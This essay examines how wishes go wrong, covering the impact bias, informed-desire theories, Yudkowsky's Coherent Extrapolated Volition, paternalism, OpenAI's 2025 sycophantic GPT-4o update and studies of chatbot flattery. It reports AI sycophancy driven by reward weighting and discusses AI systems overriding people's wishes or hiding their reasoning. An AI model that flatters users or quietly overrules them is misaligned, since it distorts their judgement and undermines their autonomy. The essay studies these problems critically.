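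Later work suggests that the impact bias is smaller than it first looked. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that studies usually ask how people feel in general, and that people predicting their feelings misread this question. Someone just asked to imagine losing an election thinks the question is about the election, while someone who lost one weeks ago thinks it is about his whole life. When the researchers asked explicitly about feelings towards the event, people predicted more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias still appears in studies that avoid this confusion.

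Even a large disappointment would not prove that a wish was a mistake. People knowingly choose things that make them no happier, such as caring for a sick parent, and may be glad they did.

### What people would want if they knew everything

Some philosophers would say that the man who wished for fame wanted it only because he knew too little about it. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed version of him who reasoned without mistakes would want him to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

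The informed Lonnie is an adviser, and what he would want for himself does not matter. This is sensible, because knowledge changes what people want. Somebody who knew the ending of every detective novel might not care to read one, but could still recommend one to a friend.

The theory handles small mistakes like Lonnie's well. David Sobel and Connie Rosati, in papers published in 1994 and 1995, argued that it fails on larger questions such as how to live. To compare a nun's life with a racing driver's, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all this knowledge. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones. Having known other ways of life, he could never learn what it is like to grow up in a small religious community and know of nothing else. He might instead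 forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust his advice after that.

Rosati's main objection was that someone who had absorbed so much would probably have a different character, so a shy man could reasonably ask why that person's advice should have any authority for him. Sobel added that such a being might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that its former self would be better off dead.

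The theory depends on how the wisher himself would react to the information, so Sobel's objection still applies even though a superintelligence could hold far more information than a person can. If the machine used its own reaction instead, it would be deciding for him.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar for all of humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B.

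Under the proposal, a superintelligence would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. The third condition covers cases such as Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people influence each other, so the machine should not predict what each person would become alone.

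The machine would first use the results to work out what kind of machine humanity would want, rather than immediately using them to run the world. The answer might be a different procedure or no machine at all. The designers of the first procedure would still have to make several choices.

Yudkowsky would start with the wishes of everyone now alive, partly because programmers deserve no larger say than anybody else, and partly to give people no reason to fight over who builds the machine. Humanity could then decide whether to add chimpanzees. He thought granting each person's wishes separately was too risky as a starting point, because such a system could never turn itself into a collective one, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could later hand decisions back to individuals. He also worried that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a machine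 that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might produce something very strange.

Another choice is how far to extrapolate. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as someone explained it. He might need years of education to agree with a wiser Fred, and might find an even wiser Fred incomprehensible. That last Fred is much like Rosati's stranger. Yudkowsky would give the stranger's warnings more weight than his instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

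This precaution is reasonable, but a stranger's bans can be as oppressive as his orders. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might consider it a crime to send children to school. If enough of our future selves agreed, we might lose our schools without understanding why.

People's wishes may also conflict however much they learn. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and he did not want a simple majority vote. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If nobody could predict what people would decide, it would leave the options open. Within days he began to doubt some of these rules, because building compromise into the first procedure might make it too hard to replace.

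Extrapolating people's wishes does not guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would still be selfish after extrapolation and would vote to exclude everyone else. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights because he thinks that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a possible safeguard, he suggests a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

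### Overruling people for their own good

A machine that acts on what people would want may refuse their actual wishes. Overriding someone's choice for his own benefit is called paternalism, and John Stuart Mill gave two main reasons against it in *On Liberty* (1859). The first is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than he does. The second is that people develop judgement only by making choices, and a way of life can be good for someone partly because he chose it. A superintelligence might know enough to overcome the first objection, but knowledge could not overcome the second, because a choice the machine made for someone would not be his own.

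Yudkowsky accepts much of this in dealings between people. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he considers the matter settled, because humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He makes an exception for genies. Suppose Fred's wish is dangerous, the genie tries to explain why, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop answering back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between a bullet and a genie that then grants the wish.

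The exception is easy to accept when the wish would kill Fred, but much harder when he wants to leave a good job and become a painter. A better-informed Fred might advise against it, but many people would say Fred is entitled to find out for himself.

Yudkowsky also thinks that the machine should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, since they might stop working out their own philosophies and ask the machine instead. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, worry about this kind of hidden steering. They want AI to help people flourish, but they distinguish between a system that someone has authorised to hold him to his long-term aims and one whose makers chose the aims for him. They would also let people choose a system that just follows instructions. A system can refuse a wish without overruling the wisher only if he has asked it to hold him to his long-term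 aims.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

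Some invented numbers show how a modest change in the reward could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share a of the reward, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − a) + 0.5a

flattering: 0.6(1 − a) + 0.9a

The frank answer scores higher as long as a is less than one third. When a is 30%, it scores 0.71 and the flattering answer scores 0.69. When a is 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training will favour flattery.

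Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that releasing the update was "the wrong call".

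The users were probably honest about what they enjoyed, but it was a mistake to treat their approval as a measure of what was good for them.

### Whether people want to be flattered

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one model, one of them instructed to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering. But people who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. People did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

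In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

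Flattery can also affect people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Those who used a flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those who used a less agreeable one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to make amends, but rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments and 2,405 people.

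In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed their lives with a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people. They averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot's users spent about as much time with others as before, so it may have raised their standard for feeling understood.

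*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The study also included people who had no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market, and said which way they were leaning before each one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their first leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who had no chatbot, and they became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the opposite.

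Conlon and Schwardmann also tried a more flattering version of the chatbot. It reduced this effect, but didn't push people further towards their first leanings than having no chatbot did. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Among 54 other models, there was no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

People therefore seem to like a limited amount of flattery, and current models may already supply about as much as they want. The harm is clearest in personal conflicts, perhaps because a chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel and has few facts to add, whereas in a decision about money, useful information can outweigh the flattery. But most studies of personal conflicts compare one kind of chatbot with another, so we can't tell from them whether people would have judged better without one.

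### Trying a wish out first

Some remedies are more modest than working out what an ideal version of someone would want. They leave the choice with the wisher but help him discover a mistake before it does too much harm.

The wisher could try out the wish first. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people predict their feelings better in areas where they have experience, so a week in the grand house would probably teach him more than any description. But OpenAI's trial was also a preview, and the users liked it. A short trial measures the first pleasure, which may fade, and can miss harm that builds up slowly.

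A preview can also put people off something good. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge might likewise reject a good future because it looked shocking.

Reversible steps handle slow or unexpected harm better, because nobody has to foresee it. OpenAI could undo its mistake because it still had the old model, though it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A machine granting a large wish could do it in stages and keep whatever it would need to undo them.

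However, being able to reverse a choice can make people less happy with it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported in 2002 that students who could later exchange a photograph they had chosen liked it less than students whose choice was final, and that people did not expect this. A wish can also change the person who would have to reverse it. Someone granted a wish to be content with whatever happens will never complain about the result. Flattery may do something similar on a smaller scale. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People thought these chatbots were unbiased, so they would see little reason to stop using them, even though they could do so at any time.

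A waiting period helps with wishes that come from a passing mood, such as anger. It may help with calmer wishes too. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which people imagined a good day in a year's time as pleasant throughout, but expected a good day tomorrow to include some annoyances. A machine could therefore ask again just before it grants a wish, when the person can picture the drawbacks more easily. Delay makes most sense for wishes that nobody can undo. It doesn't prevent mistakes that people would still make after reflection, and it could be fatal when someone wishes for their mother to be rescued from a burning building.

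People can also decide in advance how they want a machine to treat them. A writer might tell a chatbot to criticise his drafts honestly, however much he protests. Laukkonen and colleagues would presumably count this as guidance he has consented to. But he may later tell it to stop and just say something kind. He means both requests, so even a perfectly obedient machine would have to choose between them.
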